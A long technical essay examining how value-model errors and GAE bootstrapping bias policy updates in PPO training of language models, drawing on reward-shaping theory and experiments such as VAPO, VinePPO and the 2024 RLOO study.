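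$$-c + c\,(1-\lambda^{D-1}) = -c\,\lambda^{D-1}$$

For a token that ends the response, $D$ is 1 and the advantage falls by $c$. For a token with 99 more to follow, at λ = 0.95, it falls by less than 1% of $c$. Continuing therefore earns a bonus of nearly $c$ over stopping. At λ = 1, both advantages fall by $c$ and the bonus disappears.

Suppose a policy can stop now with a 60% chance of being right, or write 100 more tokens and have a 55% chance. If the value model is too high by 0.1 everywhere, the estimate for continuing is about 0.65 while the value of stopping is still 0.6, so the update favours continuing. If every value is instead 0.1 too low, the update favours stopping at 60% even when continuing would give a 65% chance, because the estimate for continuing is only about 0.55.

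The bonus for a longer continuation never exceeds $c$, but it applies again at every point where the policy could stop, since each token has its own advantage. One can also view it as a reward of $(1-\lambda)c$ per token, or 0.005 here. Schulman and colleagues deliberately used a similar reward when they trained simulated robots to walk. They gave the two-legged robot a constant 0.2 per time step, because the penalties in its reward might otherwise have led it to end each attempt as quickly as possible by falling over. A constant error in the value model creates an unintended incentive of the same sort in language-model training.

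In practice, value errors are rarely constant, and errors that vary with position can also affect response length. For example, Yuan and colleagues saw responses become much shorter early in PPO training and traced this to value estimates that were too low near the start of a response.

*Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) studies policies that learn partly from a fixed guess about future returns, and proves that adding a constant to every guess leaves the bias unchanged. This is consistent with the length effect because the theorem covers a process that never ends, where the constant applies to every state the policy can reach and no choice can avoid it. The same would hold for text if the value after the final token were also too high by $c$. Fixing that value at 0 is correct, since no reward remains, but a constant error everywhere else then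 distorts the decision to stop.

### Value estimates as shaping rewards

Researchers studied a closely related problem in reward shaping long before language models. Reward shaping means adding smaller rewards along the way to guide a learner when the real reward comes rarely. Grześ (2017) recounts in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that early experimenters found that if they rewarded a learner for entering some area and did not penalise it for leaving, it could collect more reward by repeatedly leaving and re-entering.

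Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays the learner the difference between the new potential and the old one at each step. Without discounting, the shaped reward is

$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied adding a reward at each step equal to the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one. They proved that this leaves the best policy unchanged, however poorly the potential reflects real progress. They also proved that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the task.

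This is because the potentials of the intermediate states cancel, so over a response that goes from $s_0$ to a final state $s_N$, the added rewards sum to $\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$. Every response to a prompt starts from the same $s_0$, so that term can't affect which response is best. The final term can, as Grześ showed with a counterexample. One final state has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while another has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With no discounting, the shaped reward is 110 for the first and 1,000 for the second, so training favors the second. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to 0 wherever an episode stops. PPO meets this condition when the value after the last token is 0. By the same argument, the value must also be 0 after a response that hits a length limit, if training treats that as the end.

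Schulman and colleagues pointed out that GAE is potential-based shaping with one change. If the potential is the value model's estimate, the shaped reward is exactly the TD error. GAE sums these shaped rewards but multiplies the one $l$ steps ahead by $\lambda^l$. The shaping terms cancel only at $\lambda = 1$, where this extra discount disappears, and the guarantee of Ng and colleagues then holds for any value model.

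Suppose a token takes the response into a passage that the value model overrates by 0.2, and the estimate returns to normal 20 tokens later. The token gets full credit for the rise of 0.2. With λ = 0.95, the matching fall has a weight of only 0.36, so it subtracts about 0.07. The token keeps a net credit of nearly 0.13 for an improvement that never happened. This resembles the old shaping failure, except that here the learner is penalized too little for leaving, rather than not at all.

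Rearranging the sum shows what the policy receives over a whole response:

$$\hat A_t = -V(s_t) + \sum_{l=0}^{D-1}\lambda^l\Big[r_{t+l} + (1-\lambda)\,V(s_{t+l+1})\Big]$$

Apart from the baseline, the advantage estimate is the return in a different task, where later rewards count for less and the policy receives an added reward at every token equal to $1-\lambda$ times the value model's estimate. The added rewards make up for the discount on average if the estimates are exact, but wrong estimates give the policy an incentive to write text with high value estimates and to keep those estimates high for as long as possible.

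Cheng and colleagues analysed this altered task using a guess $h$ that stays fixed during a round of training. In their analysis, the ideal guess is the value under the best possible policy, and a guess's usefulness depends on whether it ranks states correctly, not on how close it is on average. In their example, a row of ten states, the best policy always moves right. A random policy's returns followed the same trend along the row as the best achievable returns, and a guess based on them led to the best policy even with λ at 0.5 or below. A guess based on a short-sighted policy's returns did not at λ = 0.5, although that policy earned more than the random one from the starting state.

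Their bound on the bias also depends on underestimates at states the best policy would visit, where they make good actions look worse than they are, and on overestimates at states the trained policy visits, which change as it learns. A value model can therefore be accurate on the text the policy writes today and still mislead it later by overestimating the value of some kind of text it hasn't yet tried.

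Training on an altered task can still help, because the altered task can be much easier to learn. On a simulated hopping robot with a reward defined by the simulator, Cheng and colleagues got their best results with λ nearly constant at 0.95, and performance dropped when they raised it above 0.98. Their value estimates came from a network fitted to the returns of earlier policies, so the estimates were presumably good enough that the benefit of an easier task outweighed the bias.

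### Is there a distorted objective?

It is tempting to say that a policy with wrong value estimates maximises a distorted objective, in which those estimates stand in for part of the reward. For a single decision, this is exactly right. In the two-token example, with the value model fixed, the one-step update is the gradient of

$$0.5\,\pi(A) + 0.7\,\pi(B)$$

The policy is trained to maximize the expected value estimate after the first token, whereas the true objective is the expected chance of success. This training moves the probability of B towards 1, and the success rate falls from 55% to 50%.

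With more than one decision, there may be no such formula. Many reinforcement learning algorithms discount future rewards when evaluating an action, but omit the factor $\gamma^t$ that the exact gradient of the discounted return applies to the action at step $t$. Nota and Thomas (2019) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function.

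GAE with a fixed value model has the same structure, with λ in place of γ. Its advantages come from the altered task, which discounts later rewards by λ, but training doesn't multiply the update for token $t$ by $\lambda^t$. If the value model outputs 0 everywhere, GAE is exactly an ordinary λ-discounted return.

Their counterexample carries over to other fixed value models too. Let a policy first decide whether to attempt a question, which it does with probability $p = \sigma(\theta_1)$. If it declines, the reward is 0. If it attempts the question, it answers correctly with probability $q = \sigma(\theta_2)$ and earns 1, or answers wrongly and earns 0. The value model assigns a fixed estimate $v$ to the point between the two choices. The expected updates to the two parameters are

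$$F_1 = \sigma'(\theta_1)\big[(1-\lambda)v + \lambda q\big], \qquad F_2 = p\,\sigma'(\theta_2)$$

where $\sigma'$ is the slope of σ. If these were the two slopes of one smooth function, the rate at which $F_1$ changes with $\theta_2$ would have to equal the rate at which $F_2$ changes with $\theta_1$. Instead,

$$\frac{\partial F_1}{\partial\theta_2} = \lambda\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2), \qquad \frac{\partial F_2}{\partial\theta_1} = \sigma'(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2)$$

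The two agree only at λ = 1. This does not depend on the estimate $v$, so no fixed $v$ avoids the problem, not even one that is correct for the current policy.

If the updates followed an objective, the total gain between two policies would be the same by any route. But with λ = 0 and $v$ = 0.5, when $p$ and $q$ both rise from 0.5 to 0.9, the gains implied by the updates add up to 0.56 if $p$ rises first and 0.40 if $q$ rises first, so no single objective fits both. At λ = 0.95 the discrepancy shrinks to 0.008, so in this tiny example the updates nearly follow an objective at common settings.

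There are several situations in which the notion is exact even with many decisions:

- At λ = 1, the objective is the true expected return.
- If training did multiply each token's update by $\lambda^t$, a fixed value model would give the gradient of the discounted return in the altered task. With λ = 0.95, however, the 100th token would then learn at less than 1% of the rate of the first.
- Within one batch, PPO holds the samples and advantages fixed and climbs a well-defined function. Nota and Thomas exclude such functions from their result. The next batch brings new samples and a new function.

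A value model that stayed exact as the policy changed would also remove the difficulty. In the example, $v$ would equal $q$ at all times, $F_1$ would become $\sigma'(\theta_1)q$, and the two updates would again be the gradient of the true success rate, $pq$. Real value models lag behind the policy. In *Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient*, Wen, Kumar and colleagues (2021) describe the pair as players in a game in which one moves first and the other responds, so the estimates that the policy learns from depend partly on what the policy has just done. They derive the correction that would turn the usual update into the true policy gradient. Approximate versions of this correction improved training on small tabular problems and continuous control tasks.

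Over a whole training run, then, it is safer to describe the update as the gradient of the true objective plus a bias that changes over time than as the gradient of a "distorted objective". *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) likewise treats the discounting shortcut as a biased approximation to the undiscounted gradient, not as the gradient of a different objective.

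This distinction matters in practice because an update that doesn't optimise any objective can lead to a policy that is poor under every sensible one. Nota and Thomas constructed a task in which one parameter sets the probability of choosing action 1 over action 2 at every step. At the first step, action 1 earns 2 more than action 2. At the second step, it earns 4 less but leads to a later reward that is 200 higher. Always choosing action 1 therefore maximises both the first step's reward and the total. With γ = 0, however, each step's update counts only that step's reward, so the loss of 4 at the second step outweighs the gain of 2 at the first. Training drives the policy towards always choosing action 2, which is the worst possible policy by either measure.

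A language model also uses the same parameters at every token, and errors in the value model could have the same effect as those misleading immediate rewards. This shows only that such an outcome is possible. Nota and Thomas note that methods using the shortcut have worked well in practice, and that nobody has fully explained why.

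## Have wrong value estimates misdirected language models?

The clearest case comes from ByteDance, the Chinese technology company. In March 2025, Yuan and colleagues reported training a 32-billion-parameter model on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition. The reward was verifiable, with a program checking only the model's final answer and giving 1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. The team used PPO with two common settings, λ = 0.95 and a value model that began as a copy of a reward model. Soon after training started, responses became much shorter and accuracy on the test problems fell.

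### Why the responses shrank

Yuan and colleagues found the cause by elimination. The answer check didn't evidently favour longer or shorter responses. Responses that exceeded the length limit would presumably fail, which slightly favours brevity, but that can't explain why accuracy fell. The drift penalty was switched off, so the advantages were the remaining candidate. When the researchers plotted the advantages against token position, they were most inflated for the earliest tokens.

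They traced this to initializing the value model from a reward model. A reward model is trained to score a response only at its last token, so its training doesn't determine how it scores partial responses. In practice, it gave low scores to early prefixes and higher ones as the text approached completion. Used as a value model, it produces estimates that rise along the response regardless of the text's quality, and each small rise is a positive TD error. GAE adds up the TD errors from each token onward, so earlier tokens get larger advantage estimates.

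That explains the inflated advantages, but it doesn't fully explain why responses got shorter. If every possible token at a position had the same excess, it would cancel out. To shorten responses, the error must raise the advantages of some tokens more than others. Here it does so for tokens that bring the end closer, because they lead sooner to text with a high value estimate.

Suppose a policy can take a short route that ends in 40 tokens or a long one that ends in 1,000, and both have an expected score of 0. The value model's estimate starts at −0.6 and climbs steadily to 0 by the end of either route. At λ = 0.95, the expected advantage of the first token is about +0.26 on the short route and about +0.01 on the long one. Both should be 0 because the routes are equally good, and the gap of 0.25 pushes the policy toward the short route. At λ = 1, both advantages are +0.6, so there is no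 gap.

### Two repairs

Yuan and colleagues' first repair was to pretrain the value model. Before reinforcement learning began, they froze the policy, had it generate responses, and fitted the value model to the Monte Carlo returns of those responses. The loss fell quickly at first and then more slowly. They interpret the quick phase as the value model adjusting to the range of the returns, which makes sense because a reward model's scores have no fixed zero point. They think the slow phase was when it learned which tokens matter.

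The second phase seems to have helped. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the policy solved 20.6% of AIME problems with a value model pretrained for 50 steps and 30.1% with one pretrained for 100. With 150 steps of pretraining, it solved 25.1%. The researchers suggested overfitting as a possible cause of the drop, though it could also be chance.

After the value model was pretrained, the responses no longer collapsed. The reward and the starting policy were unchanged, so this is strong evidence that the value model caused the failure. The evidence that it did so through bias is slightly weaker, because Yuan and colleagues don't report a run with the faulty value model and λ = 1 for the policy, which would have separated bias from noise. Still, the bias from these errors pushes length in one direction, and noise alone would not obviously do that.

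The second repair was the separation of λ values described earlier, with 1 for the value model's targets and 0.95 for the policy's advantages.

Yuan and colleagues summarise the combined effect as a rise on AIME from 5.6 to 49.0, but the first score comes from a run limited to about 8,000 tokens and the second from one limited to about 16,000. At the shorter limit, the repaired method scored 41.9, which is still a very large gain, and GRPO, which has no value model, scored 35.8.

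They also varied the policy's λ while keeping the value model's at 1:

| λ for the policy | AIME problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 |
| 1 | 29.4 |

Once the value model had improved, some bootstrapping worked better than none. The tables have no error bars, so the difference between the results at 0.95 and 0.99 means little, but the drop at 1 is large.

Yuan and colleagues write that removing either repair hurts, but their table has no result for removing only pretraining. The run without separate λ values scored 29.4. Its row matches the λ = 1 row above on three of four measures, which suggests that both the policy and the value model used λ = 1. If so, the comparison shows the benefit of a lower λ for the policy but does not test the harm from bootstrapped value targets.

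### Can any value function be plugged in?

To justify the separate settings, Yuan and colleagues argue that a policy can use a value function learned with a different λ "without introducing additional bias". Their derivation starts from the GAE gradient, removes the baseline $V(s_t)$, and arrives at

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\left((1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{D-1}\lambda^{k-1}G_t^{(k)}+\lambda^{D-1}G_t\right)\right]$$

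They conclude that an arbitrary value function adds no bias. This is too strong because, as explained earlier, each k-step return $G_t^{(k)}$ still ends with the estimate $V(s_{t+k})$. In the example of the short and long routes, the formula holds exactly and still favours the short route for no good reason. The ByteDance experiments are also evidence against the claim, since they used a copied reward model as the value function, which the claim would allow, and the collapse followed.

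The true value of a partial response doesn't depend on λ, so value models trained with different settings of λ all estimate the same quantity. Training on Monte Carlo returns may well make those estimates more accurate in long responses, but this needs to be tested by experiment.

### Looking further ahead in longer responses

A month later, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), a ByteDance team with some of the same members, ran the missing ablation in *VAPO*. They trained a model of the same size on mathematics with a verifiable reward, kept both repairs, and made five more changes. One was the length-dependent rule described earlier, λ = 1 − 1/(αH). They reasoned that the weights on successive TD errors add up to about 1/(1 − λ), so the rule makes this sum a fixed fraction α of the response length.

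The full method scored 60 on AIME 2024, against 5 for ordinary PPO and 50 for DAPO, a strong method without a value model. Three repeated runs all peaked between 60 and 61. The team then removed one change at a time:

| Change removed | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Value pretraining | 11 |
| Separate λ values | 33 |
| Length-dependent λ | 45 |
| A looser upper limit on probability increases | 46 |
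| Equal weight for every token in the batch | 53 |
| Extra imitation of correct responses | 54 |
| Several responses per prompt | 55 |

The three changes that concern value estimates matter most. Without pretraining, the policy collapsed as it had under ordinary PPO, where the model ended up answering directly with no reasoning. This is the best confirmation of the original finding, because the collapse happened despite six other improvements. The losses from removing each change add up to 123 points, while the whole gain over PPO was 55, so the changes must depend on one another and the losses don't measure each change's share of the gain.

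The team set α to 0.05, which gives λ = 0.98 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. Even so, the real reward's weight at the first token is only about two parts in a billion for any long response. The length rule's 15 points therefore can't come from training early tokens directly on the final score.

The longer look-ahead is a more likely source. In the earlier two-token example, the value model had to correct itself within about seven tokens at λ = 0.95, but it has about 200 at λ = 0.998. Many errors in a mathematical argument probably become apparent within 200 tokens but not within seven. Under the rule, the policy still depends on the value model, but it can rely on estimates the model makes later, after more of the argument has been written.

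### A rival explanation

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unlocking the Critic* that the value model is blamed too much for unstable training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, again with a verifiable reward. Their early runs, which took 2 to 16 gradient steps on each batch of 256 to 1,024 responses, also broke down. The policy lost nearly all of its randomness in some runs and became steadily more random in others. When they took a single step on each whole batch, training remained stable for hundreds of steps. They conclude that instability in long reasoning comes from the size and noisiness of the updates.

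This is a good reason not to blame every failed PPO run on value errors, but it fits the ByteDance results less well. Yuan and colleagues stopped the collapse by pretraining the value model, without changing how many steps they took on each batch. The collapse also involved shorter outputs and a matching pattern in the advantages. The two accounts are still compatible, because taking many steps on one batch pushes the policy further in the direction of that batch's errors.

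Li and colleagues also found that a good value model can still be biased about length. Among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones tended to have lower value estimates at their last token, with a correlation of −0.43. The value model had trained for 800 steps at λ = 1, so neither an unsuitable starting point nor bootstrapped targets can fully explain the bias. With λ = 1 for the policy too, this error could not bias the policy's gradient as long as the value model served only as a baseline. If the value estimates were used in place of future reward, the error could again teach a policy to stop early.

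### Bad estimates that did not bias the gradient

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) measured the accuracy of value estimates on mathematics problems with a verifiable reward. At each step of a solution, they had the policy finish the problem 256 times and took the share of correct answers as the true value. For their larger model, with 7 billion parameters, few of the value model's estimates were within 0.05 of this figure early in training, and the share rose to 65% at best. Noise in the measurement does not explain most of the shortfall, because a perfect value model would miss the margin only about one time in nine where the true value is 0.5.

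The value model did worse on the ranking test. The researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the value model gave the best one its highest estimate. For most of training, its accuracy was little better than the one-in-five rate expected by chance. Averaging the results of a few fresh continuations from each step identified the best one far more often, so the steps did differ in quality.

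This value model scored well on the usual measure, explained variance, which is the share of the variation in returns that its estimates account for. The score was between 0.7 and 0.9, probably because returns vary mostly from problem to problem. A value model can therefore score well by identifying which problems are easy, even if it can't distinguish a good step from a bad one.

Li and colleagues' measurements support this. After 256 tokens, their value model gave the higher estimate to the eventual success in about 96% of all pairs of one success and one failure. It was almost always right when the two attempts were at different problems. When they were at the same problem, its accuracy started near chance and reached 84% only at 4,096 tokens. The policy gradient depends on comparisons within a single problem, because the tokens the policy chooses among all belong to the same problem.

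Yet none of this shows that bias misdirected the policy, because Kazemnejad and colleagues used λ = 1 for their PPO runs after trying values from 0.95 to 1. With λ = 1, the value model was only a baseline, so its errors added noise to the gradient without changing the gradient's average.

The paper's own method replaces the value model with fresh sampling. At the beginning and end of each reasoning step, the policy writes nine continuations, and the step's advantage is the difference between the two average scores. As in one-step bootstrapping, an estimate stands in for the rest of the response, but this estimate has no bias because it averages real outcomes under the current policy. The method matched PPO's best accuracy with about a third as many gradient steps on the larger model and a ninth as many on a smaller one, and took less time overall despite the extra sampling. The gain therefore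 came mainly from less noise and finer credit for each step. The measurements do suggest that λ = 1 suited that PPO because bootstrapping works poorly with a value model that ranks next steps almost at random.

### Better estimates at λ = 1

The same reasoning applies to *Start Classifying* (August 2026), which changed how the value model learns but left the policy's update alone. An ordinary value model outputs one number and learns by minimising squared error. The model in this study instead divides the range of possible values into 101 narrow bins and outputs a probability for each. Its training target is a small, smooth bump of probability centred on the observed return. The average of the bin values, weighted by their probabilities, serves as the ordinary value estimate.

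With a 7-billion-parameter model and a verifiable reward, the average score on five mathematics competitions rose from 15.88 to 18.74. With a smaller model, it rose from 15.33 to 17.18. Simpler versions helped less or not at all. Predicting success or failure as a two-way classification gave 15.50, so switching from regression to classification doesn't alone explain the gain. The tables don't include the variation between repeated training runs, which matters for differences of this size.

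The researchers also checked both value models against 256 sampled continuations from each of several thousand partial solutions. The ordinary model overestimated partial solutions that were likely to fail and underestimated those likely to succeed. Its errors were worst on partial solutions with a true chance of success below one half, where its Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.296, compared with 0.121 for the new model.

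All of these runs used λ = 1, so the gain can't come from removing bootstrap bias. Part of it may come from reduced noise. Suppose a prefix has a 10% chance of success but the value model rates it at 50%. A failure then has an advantage of −0.5 instead of −0.1, and a success has +0.5 instead of +0.9. The rare successes carry the most information, but their advantages are now only as large as those of failures, instead of nine times as large. The overestimate lowers the average advantage of every possible next token by the same 0.4, which cancels in the expected update, but it adds noise by raising the average squared advantage from 0.09 to 0.25.

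Another part may arise because PPO departs from the exact gradient, so an error that would cancel in a single exact step may not cancel in practice. When most advantages are negative, for example, the update mainly lowers the probability of the tokens that the policy sampled, and the freed probability goes to tokens it has not tried. This effect is indirect and would occur even without bootstrapping.

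The researchers put more emphasis on symmetry. Late in training, the ordinary value model gave failures an average advantage of −0.597 and successes only +0.227, while the new one gave about −0.47 and +0.46. But symmetry is the right standard only if half of the sampled tokens come from correct responses, because with an exact value model, the ratio of the failures' average to the successes', ignoring sign, equals the odds of success. The ordinary model's ratio of 2.6 would be right for a policy that succeeds 72% of the time. PPO averaged 34% on that competition, although the advantage figures leave out problems on which every attempt had the same result. The lopsided advantages are thus a sign of overestimation, but the comparison with sampled continuations is better evidence of it. The researchers say that their diagnostics don't prove that symmetry caused the better scores.

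### A case with a learned reward model

All the experiments so far used verifiable rewards. Nobody appears to have repeated the ByteDance comparison with a reward model trained on human judgements. The nearest case is a dialogue experiment in *VRPO* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model to act as an assistant in multi-turn conversations. The reward model was trained on annotated dialogues and made frequent errors.

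Under PPO, responses grew longer and longer, rather than shorter as in the ByteDance failure, and performance collapsed. GRPO, which has no value model, failed in the same way and ended slightly worse, with an average performance of 36% against PPO's 40%, so value errors can't be necessary for this failure. Zhu and colleagues attribute it to a reward model that overrated long responses, and the GRPO result supports that explanation.

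The value model still made a difference. Zhu and colleagues added training terms that limit how much detail it can retain from the text and tie its internal representation to ordinary language prediction. With this value model, response length stayed almost constant and average performance ended at 84%. One possible reading is that the constrained value model failed to learn that the reward model scores longer responses higher. That would be a value error relative to the training reward, and with λ below 1 it would push the policy away from long responses, which here would be an improvement. At λ = 1, the value model could have helped only by changing the noise and the course of training.

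The experiment can't show which of these happened, because it didn't measure value errors the way Kazemnejad and colleagues did. Zhu and colleagues judged their value models partly by how closely the estimates matched a target, which was a few steps of reward plus the value model's own later estimate. A value model can match that target well and still mispredict how the conversation will end.

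## Why have some researchers argued against bootstrapping in learning from human feedback?

The ByteDance failures involved long mathematical solutions with verifiable rewards. Ahmadian and colleagues had made the best-known argument against bootstrapping a year earlier, in 2024, when PPO with a learned value model was the standard method for RLHF. They studied short replies scored by a model of human preferences. They argued that gradient estimates already have low variance when training starts from a pretrained language model, so bootstrapping adds bias without a useful reduction in variance. They also argued that developers don't need values for partial responses, because the reward comes only at the end and developers can treat the whole response as a single action.

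### Is the variance already low?

Several earlier studies had found REINFORCE too noisy for text, where the policy chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step. Ahmadian and colleagues argued that those experiments started from random or weak models, whereas a pretrained model gives most tokens almost no probability. They measured this on Llama-7B, a 2023 language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, after fine-tuning it on dialogue. After the first token of a response, the most probable next token held about 60% of the probability at each step, and the top 16 together held more than 90%. They also found that PPO's limit on large policy changes applied less than 5% of the time, and took this as a sign of stable updates.

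Neither figure measures the gradient's variance. The second depends heavily on step size. With a learning rate of one in a million and two steps per batch, even a noisy gradient would rarely move the policy far enough to reach the limit.

The first figure supports a smaller reduction in noise than it seems to. A language model computes a number for each possible token, called a logit, and converts these numbers into probabilities $p_i$. The average squared size of the score function with respect to the logits is

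$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_z \log \pi(a)\|^2 = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

If the probability were spread evenly over 32,000 tokens, this would be almost exactly 1. If the top token holds 60% on average, the value is between 0.4 and 0.64. Concentrating the probability on a few tokens therefore roughly halves this source of noise, although it reduces the number of plausible tokens by a factor of thousands.

A longer response is also more likely to include a token that wasn't the top choice. If each of 39 tokens had a 60% chance of being the top choice, only about two responses in a billion would consist entirely of top choices. The noise in the return depends on how much the scores of the possible responses vary, which the probabilities alone don't determine.

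The argument could instead rely on another benefit of pretraining. A randomly initialised model almost never writes anything worth a high score, so its samples contain little information about how to improve. A pretrained model writes sensible replies of varying quality, and comparing their scores is informative even when the scores are noisy. Large batches also help, and the Llama runs used 2,048 responses per batch. Wei and colleagues argue that whether a value model is worth having depends on batch size, how heavily the policy relies on the value model, and the complexity of the task.

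### A response as one action

In the single-action view, the prompt is the only state in which the policy acts, and the entire response is one action. Researchers call this a bandit problem. Ahmadian and colleagues justify the view by pointing out that adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text, and that the reward model scores only complete responses.

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the REINFORCE update for a single action splits into one term per token:

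$$R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x) = \sum_t R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$$

A response-level method multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by the return of the whole response. A token-level method with λ = 1 uses only the rewards from that token onward, so the two differ by the drift penalties on earlier tokens. The current token can't change those penalties, so they add zero to the gradient on average, as a baseline does, and the two methods have the same expected gradient. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that the two views are equivalent without discounting.

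This equivalence permits the single-action view, but partial responses are still informative. In the arithmetic example, the multiplication sign raises the chance of success long before the reward arrives. Deterministic transitions remove noise from the environment, but the policy's later choices still make the return noisy. A value model can reduce that noise by using the information in partial responses, which the single-action view ignores.

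Many later methods adopted the simpler view. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) describes a general move to REINFORCE-style training without a value model, which relies on text's deterministic transitions. One such method, ReMax, has the policy write an extra response by always choosing its most probable token, and uses that response's score as the baseline. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) gives ReMax's weight on each token as $r - r_{\text{greedy}}$, the sampled response's score minus the extra response's score. The extra response doesn't depend on the sampled one, so this baseline adds no bias. Choi and colleagues still used the single-action view in 2026, with verifiable rewards.

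The view fits less well when a model acts over many turns and other software responds, because these tasks break the assumption of deterministic transitions. A system crash, for instance, can end an attempt before there is any outcome to score. The developer must then discard the attempt, assign it a fixed return or bootstrap from the last state. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), which trained a language-model agent on multi-turn tasks with returns between 0 and 1, concluded that a predictable, pessimistic estimate may be safer in such cases than an unreliable value model. In the same study, a randomly initialised value model made the policy collapse at once unless the researchers trained it first or started its output at 0.1. Although the tasks differ, these results support the wider distrust of bootstrapping.

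### Two meanings of "biased rewards"

Ahmadian and colleagues write that bootstrapping introduces bias, which "risks optimizing for biased rewards". This phrase may mean that the value model distorts the reward model's signal, so the policy learns to pursue something other than the reward model's score, or that the reward model misrepresents what people want.

The argument supports the first reading because the bias they describe comes from bootstrapping and disappears at λ = 1, whereas a reward model makes the same mistakes whatever λ is. This reading also fits the earlier result that GAE effectively adds a small reward of $1-\lambda$ times the value estimate at every token, so if the value estimates are biased, the added rewards are too.

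The two-token example shows why the readings must stay separate. Suppose that 0.6 and 0.5 are the reward model's average scores for responses that start with A and B, and that the people it represents would on reflection give them 0.4 and 0.5. Training at λ = 1 teaches the policy to write A, which the reward model scores higher than B but people would score lower. One-step bootstrapping from the faulty value estimates of 0.5 and 0.7 teaches it to write B, which is better by human standards, but only because the error in the value estimates cancels the error in the reward model. Removing the bootstrap bias makes the policy follow the reward model more closely, whether or not the reward model is right.

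Ahmadian and colleagues say that they did not study reward overoptimisation. They added random noise to the reward, but only to compare RLOO with RAFT, a method that fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring of several responses. RLOO lost less reward at the higher noise levels. Neither method bootstraps, and random noise is a different problem from a reward model that consistently favours the wrong responses.

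*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) offers a reason to expect value errors even after careful training. An ordinary value model reads a partial response and outputs a number after a fixed amount of computation. The paper cites a construction in which computing the value function is P-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps and probably can't be sped up much by working in parallel. A network of fixed depth may be unable to represent such a function, however long it trains. The result concerns specially constructed tasks, though, and doesn't show that the value of a typical chat reply is that hard to compute.

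The bias can also change with the training setup. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) adopted ByteDance's separate λ values, 0.99 for the policy and 1 for the value model. In its tests on competition mathematics with a reward for the final outcome, this made training faster and more stable than using 0.99 for both. Venkatraman and colleagues make a conditional case for dropping the value model, observing that methods without one often perform better when the value model fits poorly.

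### What the 2024 experiments found

Ahmadian and colleagues tested their argument on two tasks, both with a reward model trained on human comparisons. In the first, TL;DR, the policy summarises Reddit posts. In the second, which uses Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) data, the policy answers as a dialogue assistant. They trained Pythia-6.9B, an openly available language model, on both tasks and Llama-7B on the second.

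The most direct test of bootstrapping compared λ values of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1 in PPO, using Llama-7B on the dialogue task. The training reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily as λ decreased. The curves cover fewer than 100 training steps, and the paper doesn't report repeated runs.

They describe λ = 0.95 as a setting with minimal bias, but value estimates still make up most of the update at the start of a response. In a 39-token response, about the average length at λ = 1 on this task, the real reward has a weight of 0.14 in the first token's update and value estimates have the other 0.86. At λ = 0.5, the real reward has practically no weight. They tested no value between 0.95 and 1, where the weight rises from 0.14 to 1, so a setting such as 0.99 might have matched or beaten λ = 1.

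A low λ may also have made the value model less accurate. The paper specifies the value model's training target only for λ = 1. If the other runs used the same λ for the value model, as ordinary PPO often does, the λ = 0 run may have ended before the final score influenced the value estimates for early parts of a response. That would be a good reason not to train a value model with a low λ, but it wouldn't show that a policy learns badly from a well-trained value model.

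The second comparison used GPT-4 as the judge, on 1,000 test prompts. For summaries, it compared the policy's output with a reference summary, and for dialogue with the response that people had preferred in the original data. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won, with the average response length for Llama in the last column:

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama | Tokens per response (HH, Llama) |
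|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 16.5 |
| Policy gradient with λ = 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 | 39.1 |
| REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 | 47.2 |
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 | 60.6 |

The policy gradient with λ = 1 beat PPO by 2.8 points on summaries and by 7.2 and 20.3 points in the two dialogue settings. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of each difference is about 2 points, assuming the two sets of judgements are independent, so the gap on summaries is weak evidence. The dialogue gaps are too large for the choice of test prompts to explain, although another training run might have given different figures.

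It is less clear that bootstrapping caused the gaps. Neither the paper nor its appendix gives the λ that PPO used in this comparison, though it may well have been the usual 0.95. The λ = 1 method also drops PPO's clipping and its probability ratio. In a separate test on Llama, removing these made no meaningful difference or helped slightly, so they probably don't explain a gap of 20 points. But that test used λ = 1 throughout, and clipping might matter more when the advantages come from a poor value model.

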